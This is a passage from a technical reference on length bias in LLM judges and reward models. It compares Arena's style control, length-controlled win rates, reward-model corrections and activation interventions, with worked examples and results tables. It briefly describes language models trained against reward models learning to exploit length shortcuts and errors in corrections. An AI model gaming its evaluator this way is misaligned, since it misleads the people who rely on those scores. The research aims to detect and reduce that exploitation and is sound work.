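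| Model | Raw | Only the shortcut removed | Own coefficient | Shared coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborates | 1.2 (77%) | 0.8 (69%) | 0 (50%) | 0.4 (60%) |
| Pads | 0.4 (60%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | −0.4 (40%) |

When each model has its own length coefficient, the correction subtracts three times as much from the elaborating model as from the padding one, because the elaborating model's longer answers won more often. The shared coefficient subtracts 0.8 from both, which preserves the difference of 0.8 between them. Both still end up too low relative to the shorter baseline, because 0.8 is twice the effect of the extra words alone. Arena's correction therefore removes the shortcut plus an average amount of credit for content, so a model whose extra length is unusually rich in content keeps some of its advantage.

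LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and did not account for a correlation between length and substance. It gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the description by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang that the site still publishes, keeps the formula and the plan to run randomized trials.

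The method remains in use. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the open-source code that runs the site's leaderboards, including the extension for style features. In votes from April to July 2025, the style coefficients were fairly stable over time, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the default view. The search leaderboard, however, went back to the ordinary regression as its default in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

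In May 2026, after Arena began to include votes from battles that start inside ordinary chats, it added two more terms to its regression. One adjusts for a preference for the answer on the left. The other adjusts for an advantage held by models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Regression suits the left-right preference better than it suits length, because an answer's position on the screen cannot change its content. Position therefore has no valid causal path to the vote, and adjusting for it removes no credit that an answer deserves.

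### Recent tests on judges

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tests length control as a correction for individual verdicts, with the open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The error measure is the gap between the judge's stated confidence and the reference labels in the worst of three groups: pairs where the first answer is longer, shorter or equal in length. Length control reduced this error by 42% on RewardBench, but by only 6% to 19% on four other datasets. The paper's own method, CaLLM, reduced it by 17% to 75%. CaLLM uses labeled examples to adjust the judge's confidence so that it matches the labels in many groups of comparisons at once.

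Length control did poorly partly because of the labels it was tested against. RewardBench, where it did best, uses manually verified correctness. The labels in the four other datasets are people's preferences between answers as written. If people favor the longer answer, for good or bad reasons, a prediction for answers of equal length should differ from their choices. Some of the error is also unrelated to length. On a large set of Arena votes, the uncorrected error was about 16% whether the researchers grouped the pairs by length, position or model family, which suggests general overconfidence.

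CaLLM implies a different decomposition from length control because it brings the judge's total response to length closer to people's. It therefore keeps both credit for content and any shortcut that people share. The paper states that the method does not identify whether an attribute causally influences the judge.

Researchers also use length control to study judges' preferences. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extracted features from 27,734 pairs of answers, such as whether an answer focuses on concrete, measurable processes. For each feature, they fitted a regression on the feature and the difference in word count, then computed how much the win rate would change if the feature were reversed and the length difference stayed as observed. By this measure, three judges favored concreteness, while people slightly disfavored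 it.

A length-controlled win rate measures the direct effect of a feature of the answer, with length held fixed. If concrete answers are longer because they spell out more steps, the measure leaves out the credit for those steps. In a set of questions about academic life, Wedgwood and colleagues found that many of the features tracked wordiness and formality. Holding length fixed removes much of what such features consist of.

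### The case for comparing at equal length

Equal-length comparison has practical advantages over removing only the shortcut. It needs only the verdicts and the lengths, so nobody has to define what counts as a point or check an edit. The result is still a win rate, with 50% for the baseline. Developers also gain little from asking their models for longer answers. A metric that kept credit for content would need a reliable way to recognize padding, and developers would try to fool it.

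The length-controlled comparison is also the right one when length is a free choice of style. In the worked example, the baseline would make the same two additional points if someone asked it for 200 more words. Those two points reflect a default setting that a user can change with one sentence. Only the one further point shows that the new model is better at a given length. Dubois and colleagues make the related argument that people usually want a benchmark to evaluate the model, not the prompt that came with it.

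The argument is weaker when choosing the length is part of the skill. Most users don't specify a length, and a good answerer judges whether a question needs a sentence or a page. A model that makes this choice well gets no credit for it when answers are compared at equal length. Dubois and colleagues list the wish to compare answers at the same length as a simplifying assumption of their metric.

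Models can also differ in how well they use extra words. Suppose the baseline made only half a point per 100 extra words, while the new model still made one. At the baseline's usual length, the new model would lead by one point, or 0.4 in log-odds. If both answers were 200 words longer, it would lead by two points, or 0.8. The lead at equal length would then depend on the length chosen, so a leaderboard would have to state the length at which it compares the models.

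## Correcting and training reward models: which path each method removes

Leaderboard maintainers can correct a judge's verdicts afterward, but developers need to correct a reward model's scores before using them to train a language model. Because the language model is trained to raise those scores, it can learn to exploit errors in the correction. Some published methods subtract the part of the score that length predicts, others train a separate component for length, and others start from a causal diagram.

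### Subtracting what length predicts

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected score = score − α × length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested the length penalty with α = 0.001 per character, a value taken from earlier work. At about six characters per word, 100 extra words lower the reward by 0.6. For two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues ran on RewardBench2, that is 6% and 21% of the average reward gap between better and worse responses. The same α therefore corrects some models much more strongly than others.

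A penalty can remove only the shortcut if α equals the effect of padding. Without the interaction, the worked example's judge adds 0.4 per extra point and 0.2 per extra 100 words, so the right penalty is 0.2 per 100 words.

Huang and colleagues' own method estimates the correction from the scores. They assume that a score is the sum of a calibrated score and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they fit a curve of score against length by locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives nearby responses more weight. The correction is then

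corrected lead of A over B = raw lead − (curve at A's length − curve at B's length)

The method needs no labels or retraining, and it processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. But it assumes that responses have the same true quality on average, whatever their length, which is false whenever the valid path has an effect.

The worked example shows the consequence, in a calculation made for this reference. Like the earlier regression on length alone, the curve rises by 0.6 per 100 words, although padding is worth only 0.2. Subtracting the curve leaves

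corrected score = 0.4 × extra points − 0.4 × extra hundreds of words

| Version | Raw | Penalty equal to the shortcut | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Dense | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Elaborated | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

After calibration, the elaborated answer gets no credit for its two extra points, and the padded one scores well below the original. The corrected score measures whether a response makes more or fewer points than is usual for its length.

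On RewardBench, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. The changes ranged from −1.02 to +9.22, and models with a stronger preference for length gained more. Many of these models probably overvalued length. But these are net gains, so calibration could also have made some models reject longer answers that they had correctly preferred.

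*Reward Bias Substitution* retested the method on five reward models, using each to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before calibration. On school mathematics problems, all five ended with positive correlations, and one model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate. A likely reason is that the curve pools all prompts, so it mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and only the latter affect which response the model picks.

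Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into training. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, then a small network that receives only a response's length and learns to track the reward. In the last stage, the two take turns training, and the reward model's loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(score, score predicted from length)|

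where ρ is the correlation. The fitted curves rise almost linearly for short responses, flatten for longer ones and sometimes dip at the end, so a single α would fit them poorly.

A better curve still does not separate the two paths. In the worked example, the calibrated formula has no correlation with length, but only because its penalty for words cancels the reward for points. FiMi-RM's second term pushes the model toward the same result, while the Bradley-Terry term opposes this when people preferred longer responses, so the trained model should end up somewhere in between.

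FiMi-RM became less accurate on test pairs where people had preferred the longer response, which made up 58% of the set, and more accurate on the rest, so overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is no loss of ability, because a model that only counted words would get every pair in the larger group right. Such a model would, but the same pattern would also appear if a model had started giving less credit for content.

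To remove only the shortcut, the correction needs a measure of content. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a general form of subtraction that regresses the reward on several features together and removes only the term for the targeted one. If the features included points of content, the length coefficient in the worked example would be 0.2, and the subtraction would remove only the shortcut. Retraining on edited pairs, as Kim and colleagues did, also supplies information about content.

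### Giving length its own component

Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced ODIN in 2024. It puts two outputs on one language model, a quality score and a length score, and trains their sum to predict preferences. An additional loss term keeps the quality score uncorrelated with length and ties the length score to it:

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Developers then discard the length score. If longer responses usually have more content, some of the credit for that content goes with it.

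Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured this cost and tried to reduce it. Their method, ALBM, keeps the two scores and adds a third output that reads only the prompt:

score = quality score + prompt weight × length score

They compared it with ODIN and with rebalancing the training data, using the WebGPT questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where people preferred the longer response | Errors on other pairs |
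|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Rebalanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ODIN mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Its two error rates average 42.1%, compared with 41.8% for the ordinary model. ALBM's average 38.5%, so it became somewhat better at telling when the longer response was better. All three corrected models have correlations near zero, so that statistic is of little use for identifying which credit a method removed.

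The prompt weight cannot depend on what a response contains. On a prompt that calls for detail, the padded and elaborated salt answers would get about the same length credit because they are the same length, unless the length score has also learned something about content. ALBM restores credit for length on prompts where readers tend to want more, which also restores the shortcut on those prompts.

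ALBM still seems to be an improvement in practice. GPT-4o preferred the language model trained with ALBM in 37% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 28%, with ties in the rest. The model trained with ODIN won 28% of its comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 31%. The ordinary reward model led to the longest answers (261 on average, against 228 for ALBM), so any bias towards longer answers in GPT-4o would have worked against ALBM.

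Sometimes the user states how long the answer should be. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) trains a reward model to distinguish preferences about meaning from requirements about length. Its response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model is trained on an augmented dataset and is meant to reduce length bias and help models follow length instructions. This method fits the earlier case of a user who asks for 50 words and gets 200, but it does not determine how much credit length deserves when the user makes no request.

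### Starting from a causal diagram

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt, and artifacts such as length and formatting, which depend only on the responses. The paper proves that ordinary training cannot always reveal whether artifacts affect the preference. If signal and artifact correlate perfectly, a model that uses both fits the data just as well as one that uses only the signal. The short and elaborated salt answers raise the same problem.

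The remedy adds comparisons with responses written for other prompts. An on-topic response beats an off-topic one regardless of length, and two off-topic responses tie. Each original pair yields 14 new comparisons, of which eight have a winner and six are ties. Because off-topic responses have no relevant content, the ties discourage the reward model from giving credit for length alone. None of the new labels penalizes a response for making more relevant points.

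Adding these comparisons comes closer to targeting the shortcut than removing all correlation with length does. But none of them pairs an on-topic answer with a padded copy of itself. The original pairs also stay in the training data, so a model can still learn that the longer of two on-topic answers usually wins. Liu and colleagues' claim that training on the mixture leaves no causal arrow from artifacts to preference therefore seems too strong. The method did raise accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%.

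*CoLD* subtracts the length path explicitly, for reward models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. Let P(c, ℓ) be the reward for a step with correctness c and length ℓ, and let c\* and ℓ\* be reference values. Leaving out a noise variable, the derivation is

total effect = P(c, ℓ) − P(c\*, ℓ\*)

length path = P(c\*, ℓ) − P(c\*, ℓ\*)

total effect − length path = P(c, ℓ) − P(c\*, ℓ)

The reference length cancels, leaving the effect of correctness at the step's actual length, including any interaction between the two. With the original content as the reference, the worked example's judge with the interaction has a total effect of 1.6, of which 0.4 comes through the length path and 1.2 remains.

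The difficult quantity is P(c\*, ℓ), the reward for a step of the same length with its correctness removed. *CoLD* gives c\* no concrete value and acknowledges that nobody can observe such a step. In practice it uses

corrected reward = r × s − k × s − α × length

Here r is the reward model's score, and s is the output of a second network trained to track length. Both are between 0 and 1. The constant k is tuned. The first term stands for P(c, ℓ) and the other two for P(c\*, ℓ).

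The formula may rank solutions well, but it does not estimate the effect that the derivation defines. Its first two terms can be rearranged as s × (r − k). With k = 1.1, which worked well in general, r − k is negative for every step, so the formula assigns correctness a negative effect even for a perfect step. With k = 0.7, which worked best for solutions from one model, a higher s raises the corrected reward whenever r is above 0.7, apart from the small length penalty.

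The results are better evidence for the method than the formula is. For each question, the reward model chose among 16 solutions: eight originals and eight copies lengthened by repetition or wordy rewriting. A manual check of 300 pairs found that 95.3% kept their meaning. These are the results for solutions that Llama 3 70B wrote to the MATH500 problems:

| Correction | Accuracy of chosen solution | Average length |
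|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 |
| Length penalty | 44.8% | 495 |
| Locally weighted regression | 39.0% | 591 |
| *CoLD* | 49.2% | 313 |

Choosing an original over its own padded copy shortens the answer but hardly ever changes whether it is correct, so the gain in accuracy must come mostly from better choices between different solutions. *CoLD* also keeps a training loss for predicting whether steps are correct, which limits how much credit for content the length terms can remove. However, with another reward model and solutions generated by a smaller model, a version of *CoLD* without joint training lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 42.0%. A penalty 1,000 times the chosen one lowered the accuracy in the table from 49.2% to 38.8%.

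Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, let training decide what counts as spurious. Their CausalRM splits the model's internal representation of a response into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. The loss is

L_pref + λ₁ × KL_causal + λ₂ × KL_non-causal + λ₃ × L_rec − λ₄ × L_adv

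L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and L_rec makes the two parts together reproduce the original representation. L_adv is the error of a second predictor that predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part. It has a minus sign, so the representation is trained to increase that error.

Training sorts information by whether it predicts the preference labels, and no term in this loss refers to length. Yang and colleagues give length as an example of a non-causal attribute, but if the preferred responses in the data tend to be longer, length helps predict the labels, and the loss favors putting it in the causal part. So CausalRM will probably discard length only where it adds little to that prediction.

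On mathematics, CausalRM's average reward was nearly constant across response lengths, while the comparison models scored longer solutions lower, so in this test the method reduced a penalty on length rather than a preference for it. Reinforcement learning with CausalRM produced correct final answers to 74.0% of problems from the same sources as the training data, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model.

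Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add a signal for relevance instead of removing one for length. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's internal representation from the response. The squared error s is low if the response stays close to what the prompt asks. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the loss is

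−log σ((r_A − r_B) + k × (s_A − s_B))

where σ converts a lead into a probability by the Bradley-Terry formula. Lu and colleagues show that the resulting reward equals the ordinary reward minus k × s. Any credit for length in the ordinary reward is therefore still there, and only an error s that grows with padding can offset it.

Some evidence suggests that s does respond to style. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones, so s is a poor measure of content. Lu and colleagues interpret the chance result as a sign that s adds information the preference labels lack, and RewardBench accuracy did rise from 83.22% to 86.83%. Their theory also requires artifacts to be independent of the prompt's intent, but length usually depends on it because some questions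 call for longer answers.

Other methods act on signals inside a trained model, such as the neuron-level correction in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

### Tests that make the same choice

Huang et al., Zhao et al., Liu et al. and Lu et al. all cite higher length-controlled win rates as evidence that their methods work. For *RRM*, the rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. Zhao et al. call this rate a more accurate measure of quality than the ordinary win rate, but it also excludes credit for content that came with extra length.

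Suppose one developer removes only the shortcut from the worked example's judge, and the language model trained on it learns to write 200 more words with two more useful points. Another developer uses the calibrated judge, which does not raise the score for that change, so the language model keeps writing the original answers. Readers who value each useful point at 0.4 log-odds would prefer the first model's answers by 0.8 log-odds. A comparison at equal length would score the two models the same, so it would not detect the loss from removing the valid route.

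Final-answer accuracy, which *CoLD* and Yang and colleagues report, does not have this problem. It can also reveal damage that a check on length would miss. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama 3.2 3B with length penalties of varying strength. Average length fell as intended, from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The paper's explanation is that penalizing length discourages hedging, which reward models already score as a lack of confidence, so training pushes the model toward confidence instead. Shorter answers may also have left out useful content.

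The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or overcorrects. This holds even if the true quality of every response is known, because the outcome also depends on the language model being trained. The paper surveys 30 published methods and finds none with enough reported evidence to establish success. That evidence would include how true quality and other features changed after training.

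The table compares what each method removes with what it assumes about content.

| Method | Quantity removed | Assumption about content |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | A fixed amount per unit of length | The amount equals the effect of padding with content unchanged |
| Post-hoc calibration | The average score at each length | Longer responses are no better on average |
| FiMi-RM | Most of the correlation with a fitted length curve | Content does not explain that correlation |
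| ODIN | The length score | Content is uncorrelated with length |
| ALBM | The length score, except for a share set by the prompt | The prompt alone shows how much credit length deserves |
| Response-conditioned model | Length preferences unrelated to the user's request | Preferences about meaning are separable from length requirements |
| *RRM* | Credit that off-topic responses can also earn | Credit for on-topic padding disappears too |
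| *CoLD* | An estimate of the reward for length without correctness | The length network carries no information about correctness |
| CausalRM | Information that adds little to predicting preferences | The labels reflect content, not length |
| CARP | Nothing directly; it adds credit for relevance | Length is independent of what the prompt asks |

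## Holding length signals fixed inside the evaluator

A developer who has a reward model's weights can also intervene while the model processes a response. Each layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers called activations. The developer can record these numbers for one response, overwrite some of them in a second run, and have the later layers compute from the altered values. If certain activations carry the evaluator's information about length, holding them constant might remove the length shortcut without changing the response's text. Editing the text can change everything the evaluator computes from it.

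```
response ──> chosen activations ────> score
response ──> all other activations ─> score
```

Here the response is the cause, the chosen activations are the mediator and the score is the outcome. Let r(A, m(B)) be the score for response A when the chosen activations are set to the values they take for response B. When content was the mediator, computing such a score required either an edited response or an untestable assumption. Inside a network it takes two runs, one on B to save the values and one on A to insert them. Finding out what the activations represent is the hard part.

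### Choosing neurons by rank correlation

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Kazutoshi Shinoda and colleagues apply this idea to reward models with a method called CIRM. It targets five features of a response: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that also occur in the prompt.

Shinoda and colleagues drew 500 examples from RewardBench and recorded every neuron's activation after the reward model had processed the last token. For each feature, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the feature, which measures how consistently one rises or falls with the other. They then selected the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. They chose k separately for each feature, using an automated search over 100 combinations on the same 500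 examples. For GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, the search selected 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the total), including 10,000 for length. For the larger FsfairX, it selected 1,900 (0.085%), including 1,000 for length.

The paper reads the ordinary lead of response A over response B as a total effect:

total effect = r(A, m(A)) − r(B, m(B))

CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with m\*, its median over the 500 examples, for both responses:

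controlled direct effect = r(A, m\*) − r(B, m\*)

In the earlier worked example, length was the cause and content the mediator, so the controlled direct effect was the shortcut to remove. In CIRM, the whole response is the cause and the length neurons are the mediator, so the controlled direct effect is the part to keep. If the selected neurons carried only length information, CIRM would remove the shortcut and keep all credit for content.

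Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero, and copying B's values into the run on A, which gives a natural direct effect. They chose the medians because these did best on reward-model benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is a reasonable basis for choosing a tool, but the three options measure different quantities if the selected neurons interact with the rest of the network, and accuracy does not show which quantity isolates the shortcut. The medians are also more practical for training because they give each response one score, whereas with copied values a response's score depends on the response it is compared with.

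The medians may also be an unnatural combination, since each is computed separately across the collection and perhaps no single response produces them all. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to overwriting activations with averages.

### What CIRM changed on the benchmarks

The table shows accuracy on the RewardBench pairs that the researchers did not use for selection. Locally weighted regression is the calibration method that subtracts the typical score at each length.

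| Reward model | Correction | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.94% | 89.34% | 88.96% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 88.14% | 90.99% | 89.13% |
| GRM | Locally weighted regression | 90.62% | 88.35% | 88.71% |
| GRM | CIRM | 90.17% | 89.42% | 89.13% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.14% | 77.93% | 86.68% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% | 89.67% |
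| FsfairX | Locally weighted regression | 93.45% | 85.95% | 90.08% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 95.25% | 78.02% | 86.80% |

CIRM improved both models in both groups, which the paper presents as avoiding the usual trade-off, but the improvements are tiny. The percentages fit groups of 885 and 1,210 pairs, from which the counts here were calculated for this reference. With CIRM, FsfairX judged one more pair correctly in each group, and GRM judged two more correctly in the first and one more in the second. With the length penalty, FsfairX judged 15 fewer pairs correctly in the first group and 87 more in the second. FsfairX is the model that seemed to need a correction, since it was 17 points less accurate when the better response was shorter, and CIRM left that gap almost unchanged.

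RM-Bench varies style more directly. The better response has a more elaborate style than the worse one in the Easy split, the same style in the Normal split, and a plainer style in the Hard split.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Locally weighted regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
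| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Locally weighted regression lowered FsfairX's score on Easy by 29 points and raised its score on Hard by 30. The corrected model scored 20 points higher on Hard than on Easy, so it had probably begun to favor plain answers. CIRM avoided that, but it slightly lowered FsfairX's scores on Hard and overall.

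Removing a shortcut should lower accuracy somewhat wherever the shortcut happened to point to the right answer. CIRM seems to have avoided this trade-off mainly by changing the evaluators little, though Shinoda and colleagues count its small losses on Easy in its favor. An evaluator that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard, but with CIRM the gap narrowed only from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and widened from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX. Part of that gap could be justified if the elaborate answers also say more.

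The reward models' choices for training data show a similar pattern. With CIRM, the share of pairs in which GRM preferred the longer response fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, while for FsfairX it stayed at about 63%. The paper suggests that CIRM fixed too few neurons in FsfairX. Even so, a Llama 3 8B model trained on FsfairX's choices had an ordinary win rate of 51.2% with CIRM and 49.7% without it. Less preference for length can't explain that gain, which may have come from the other four features or from variation between training runs.

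### Internal mediators and content mediators

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) intervened on the internals of 41 open-weight judges and found that 82% of the biased effect they measured was indirect (confidence interval 81% to 84%). The mediators in this study are the network's own components, so the 82% is the share of the effect that passes through those components instead of going straight to the output. It does not measure how much of a length effect is valid. Feed-forward blocks carried more of the indirect effect than attention did.

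If the length-only evaluator from the salt example were a neural network, its word count would have to pass through internal components to affect the score. Its internally mediated share could therefore be 82% or more, even though none of the credit it gives depends on content. The content-only evaluator could have the same share. A high share indicates where in the network the computation happens, but not whether the credit is deserved.

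Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for a representation of length itself. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict length from the judges' activations, then removed the component of the activations along the probe's weight vector. Their measure of length bias moved from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges ended up slightly favoring shorter answers, and agreement with human labels stayed the same.

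That last result has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps removing the length signal left the evaluator scoring only content, and few verdicts had depended on length. Or the removal may have corrected some verdicts and made about as many others wrong by also removing useful information. An average agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

The paper distinguishes three claims: that information can be read from the activations, that changing the activations can change the verdict, and that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram establish the first two and leave the third open. CIRM's rank correlations are evidence for the first, and overwriting the neurons tests the second. Neither shows that a neuron affects the score because of length rather than something that accompanies it.

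One of their results is encouraging for internal corrections in general. On LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the worse answer looks better, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the judges' activations reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers regressed out length and eight other surface features. Probes with shuffled labels scored 50.7%. The activations therefore hold information beyond length about which answer is better, and a correction could in principle preserve it.

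Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, derive their directions from edited pairs, which are a better starting point than correlations in ordinary text. They studied seven kinds of surface cue, including verbosity. To make answers more verbose, a language model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases, which raised the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave by an average of 0.16 on a ten-point scale. For three cues that lower scores, adding the matching direction to the activations of an unedited answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from those of an edited answer largely restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. They conclude that the direction is sufficient to control the bias, but do not claim that it is the judge's natural pathway, which would need separate mediation tests.

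### When length neurons also carry content

Because length and content usually rise together, CIRM's selection rule has trouble distinguishing a neuron that responds to length from one that responds to content. In the worked example, a neuron that counted points and ignored length would still have a perfect rank correlation with length, so CIRM would select it.

The next table, calculated for this reference, shows three hypothetical networks. They all start with the log-odds from the worked example without the interaction and differ only in what the selected neurons carry.

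| Version | Before fixing | Neurons carry words only | Neurons carry words and half the credit for points | Neurons carry words and all the credit for points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Elaborated | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Fixing the neurons removes the shortcut in all three networks, so all three would pass a test that used only padded answers. Only the first keeps the valid route intact, and the last can no longer distinguish the answers. The result could be even worse if the selected neurons carried information about points but none about words, because fixing them would block the valid route and leave the shortcut at full strength.

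How often this happens in real reward models is unclear. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a severe case involving formatting. They made 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and computed the average difference in activations at each layer. When they subtracted this difference from every response's activations, the average accuracy of six reward models on RM-Bench fell from 66.5–70.5% to 47.6–59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the drop to entanglement, meaning that the difference they subtracted also carried information about quality.

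The method is crude and could have caused some of the damage itself. It subtracts the same amount from plain and formatted answers, which may push both outside the range the network normally handles. One model's accuracy dropped to 20.8% on Easy and rose to 81.5% on Hard, so its preference for formatting had reversed instead of disappearing.

Sun and colleagues did much better with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching off ten formatting features raised accuracy on Hard by 7.3 points on average and lowered it by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. Length may be harder to isolate because no symbol marks a response as long, whereas several of the formatting features responded to symbols such as those used for bold text.

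Fein and colleagues estimated a length direction as the average difference in final-layer activations between verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. Removing the component along this direction just before the reward model computes its score did little general harm, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the five models each picked the best of 64 new solutions to a problem, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

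Both solutions in each pair are correct, so this direction is less likely to encode correctness than neurons selected by correlation are. It could still encode elaboration, because the verbose rewrites contained more explanation. If holding the direction fixed made the evaluator give less credit for useful explanation, a test based on final answers to mathematics problems would not detect it.

Fixing neurons can also remove too little of the length signal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses which of two names completes a sentence. The effect of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they disabled the heads that normally perform this task. A reward model might have similar backups for length, in which case other neurons would supply the signal after CIRM fixed the selected ones.

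### A proposed check with padded and dense edits

The following check is this report's own proposal. It uses the original, padded, dense and elaborated versions of each answer, on prompts that were not used to choose the neurons. The auditor scores all four versions normally, then again with the neurons fixed at their medians.

If the intervention removes only the shortcut, the padded answer should lose its lead over the original, while the dense answer should keep its lead. In the table's middle case, the dense answer's lead would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, which would mean the neurons carried half the credit for content. The elaborated answer's lead over the padded one also tests whether credit for content survives, but at the greater length. Evaluators can show the desired pattern without any correction. In Soumik's tests, GPT-4o leaned only 0.04 toward the shorter answer in padded pairs but,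 like the other judges, usually chose complete answers over truncated ones.

Overwriting thousands of neurons might shrink every difference in score, regardless of what those neurons encode. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Mukherjee and Sitaram used this kind of control for position bias. Disabling the most relevant attention heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. If overwriting random neurons lowers the dense answer's lead just as much, the drop reflects general damage to the network.

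Swapping activations between versions would show how much of each route runs through the selected neurons. The auditor scores the padded answer with these neurons' values copied from the original, and the drop in score measures their part of the shortcut. Doing the same with the dense answer measures their part of the valid route. The copied values come from a real answer to the same prompt, so they avoid the artificial combination of medians. CIRM uses activations only at the last token, so the two answers don't have to line up word by word.

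The auditor should make each swap in both directions, because the results can differ greatly. In GPT-2, Vaidvanathan and colleagues copied one head's activation from a normal run into a run on an altered sentence, which raised the correct name's lead by 2.6. Copying the head's activation from the altered run into the normal run lowered the lead by only 0.3. The difference is the same kind of mediated interaction that appeared between length and content, here between the head and the rest of the network.

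The edits could also replace rank correlation as the way to choose which neurons to hold fixed. A developer would select neurons whose activations change when an answer gains padding but stay about the same when it makes more points at the same length. Neurons that respond to both edits would not be held fixed, so any part of the shortcut they carry would remain. If many neurons respond to both, the developer has to decide how much credit for content to give up to reduce the shortcut further.
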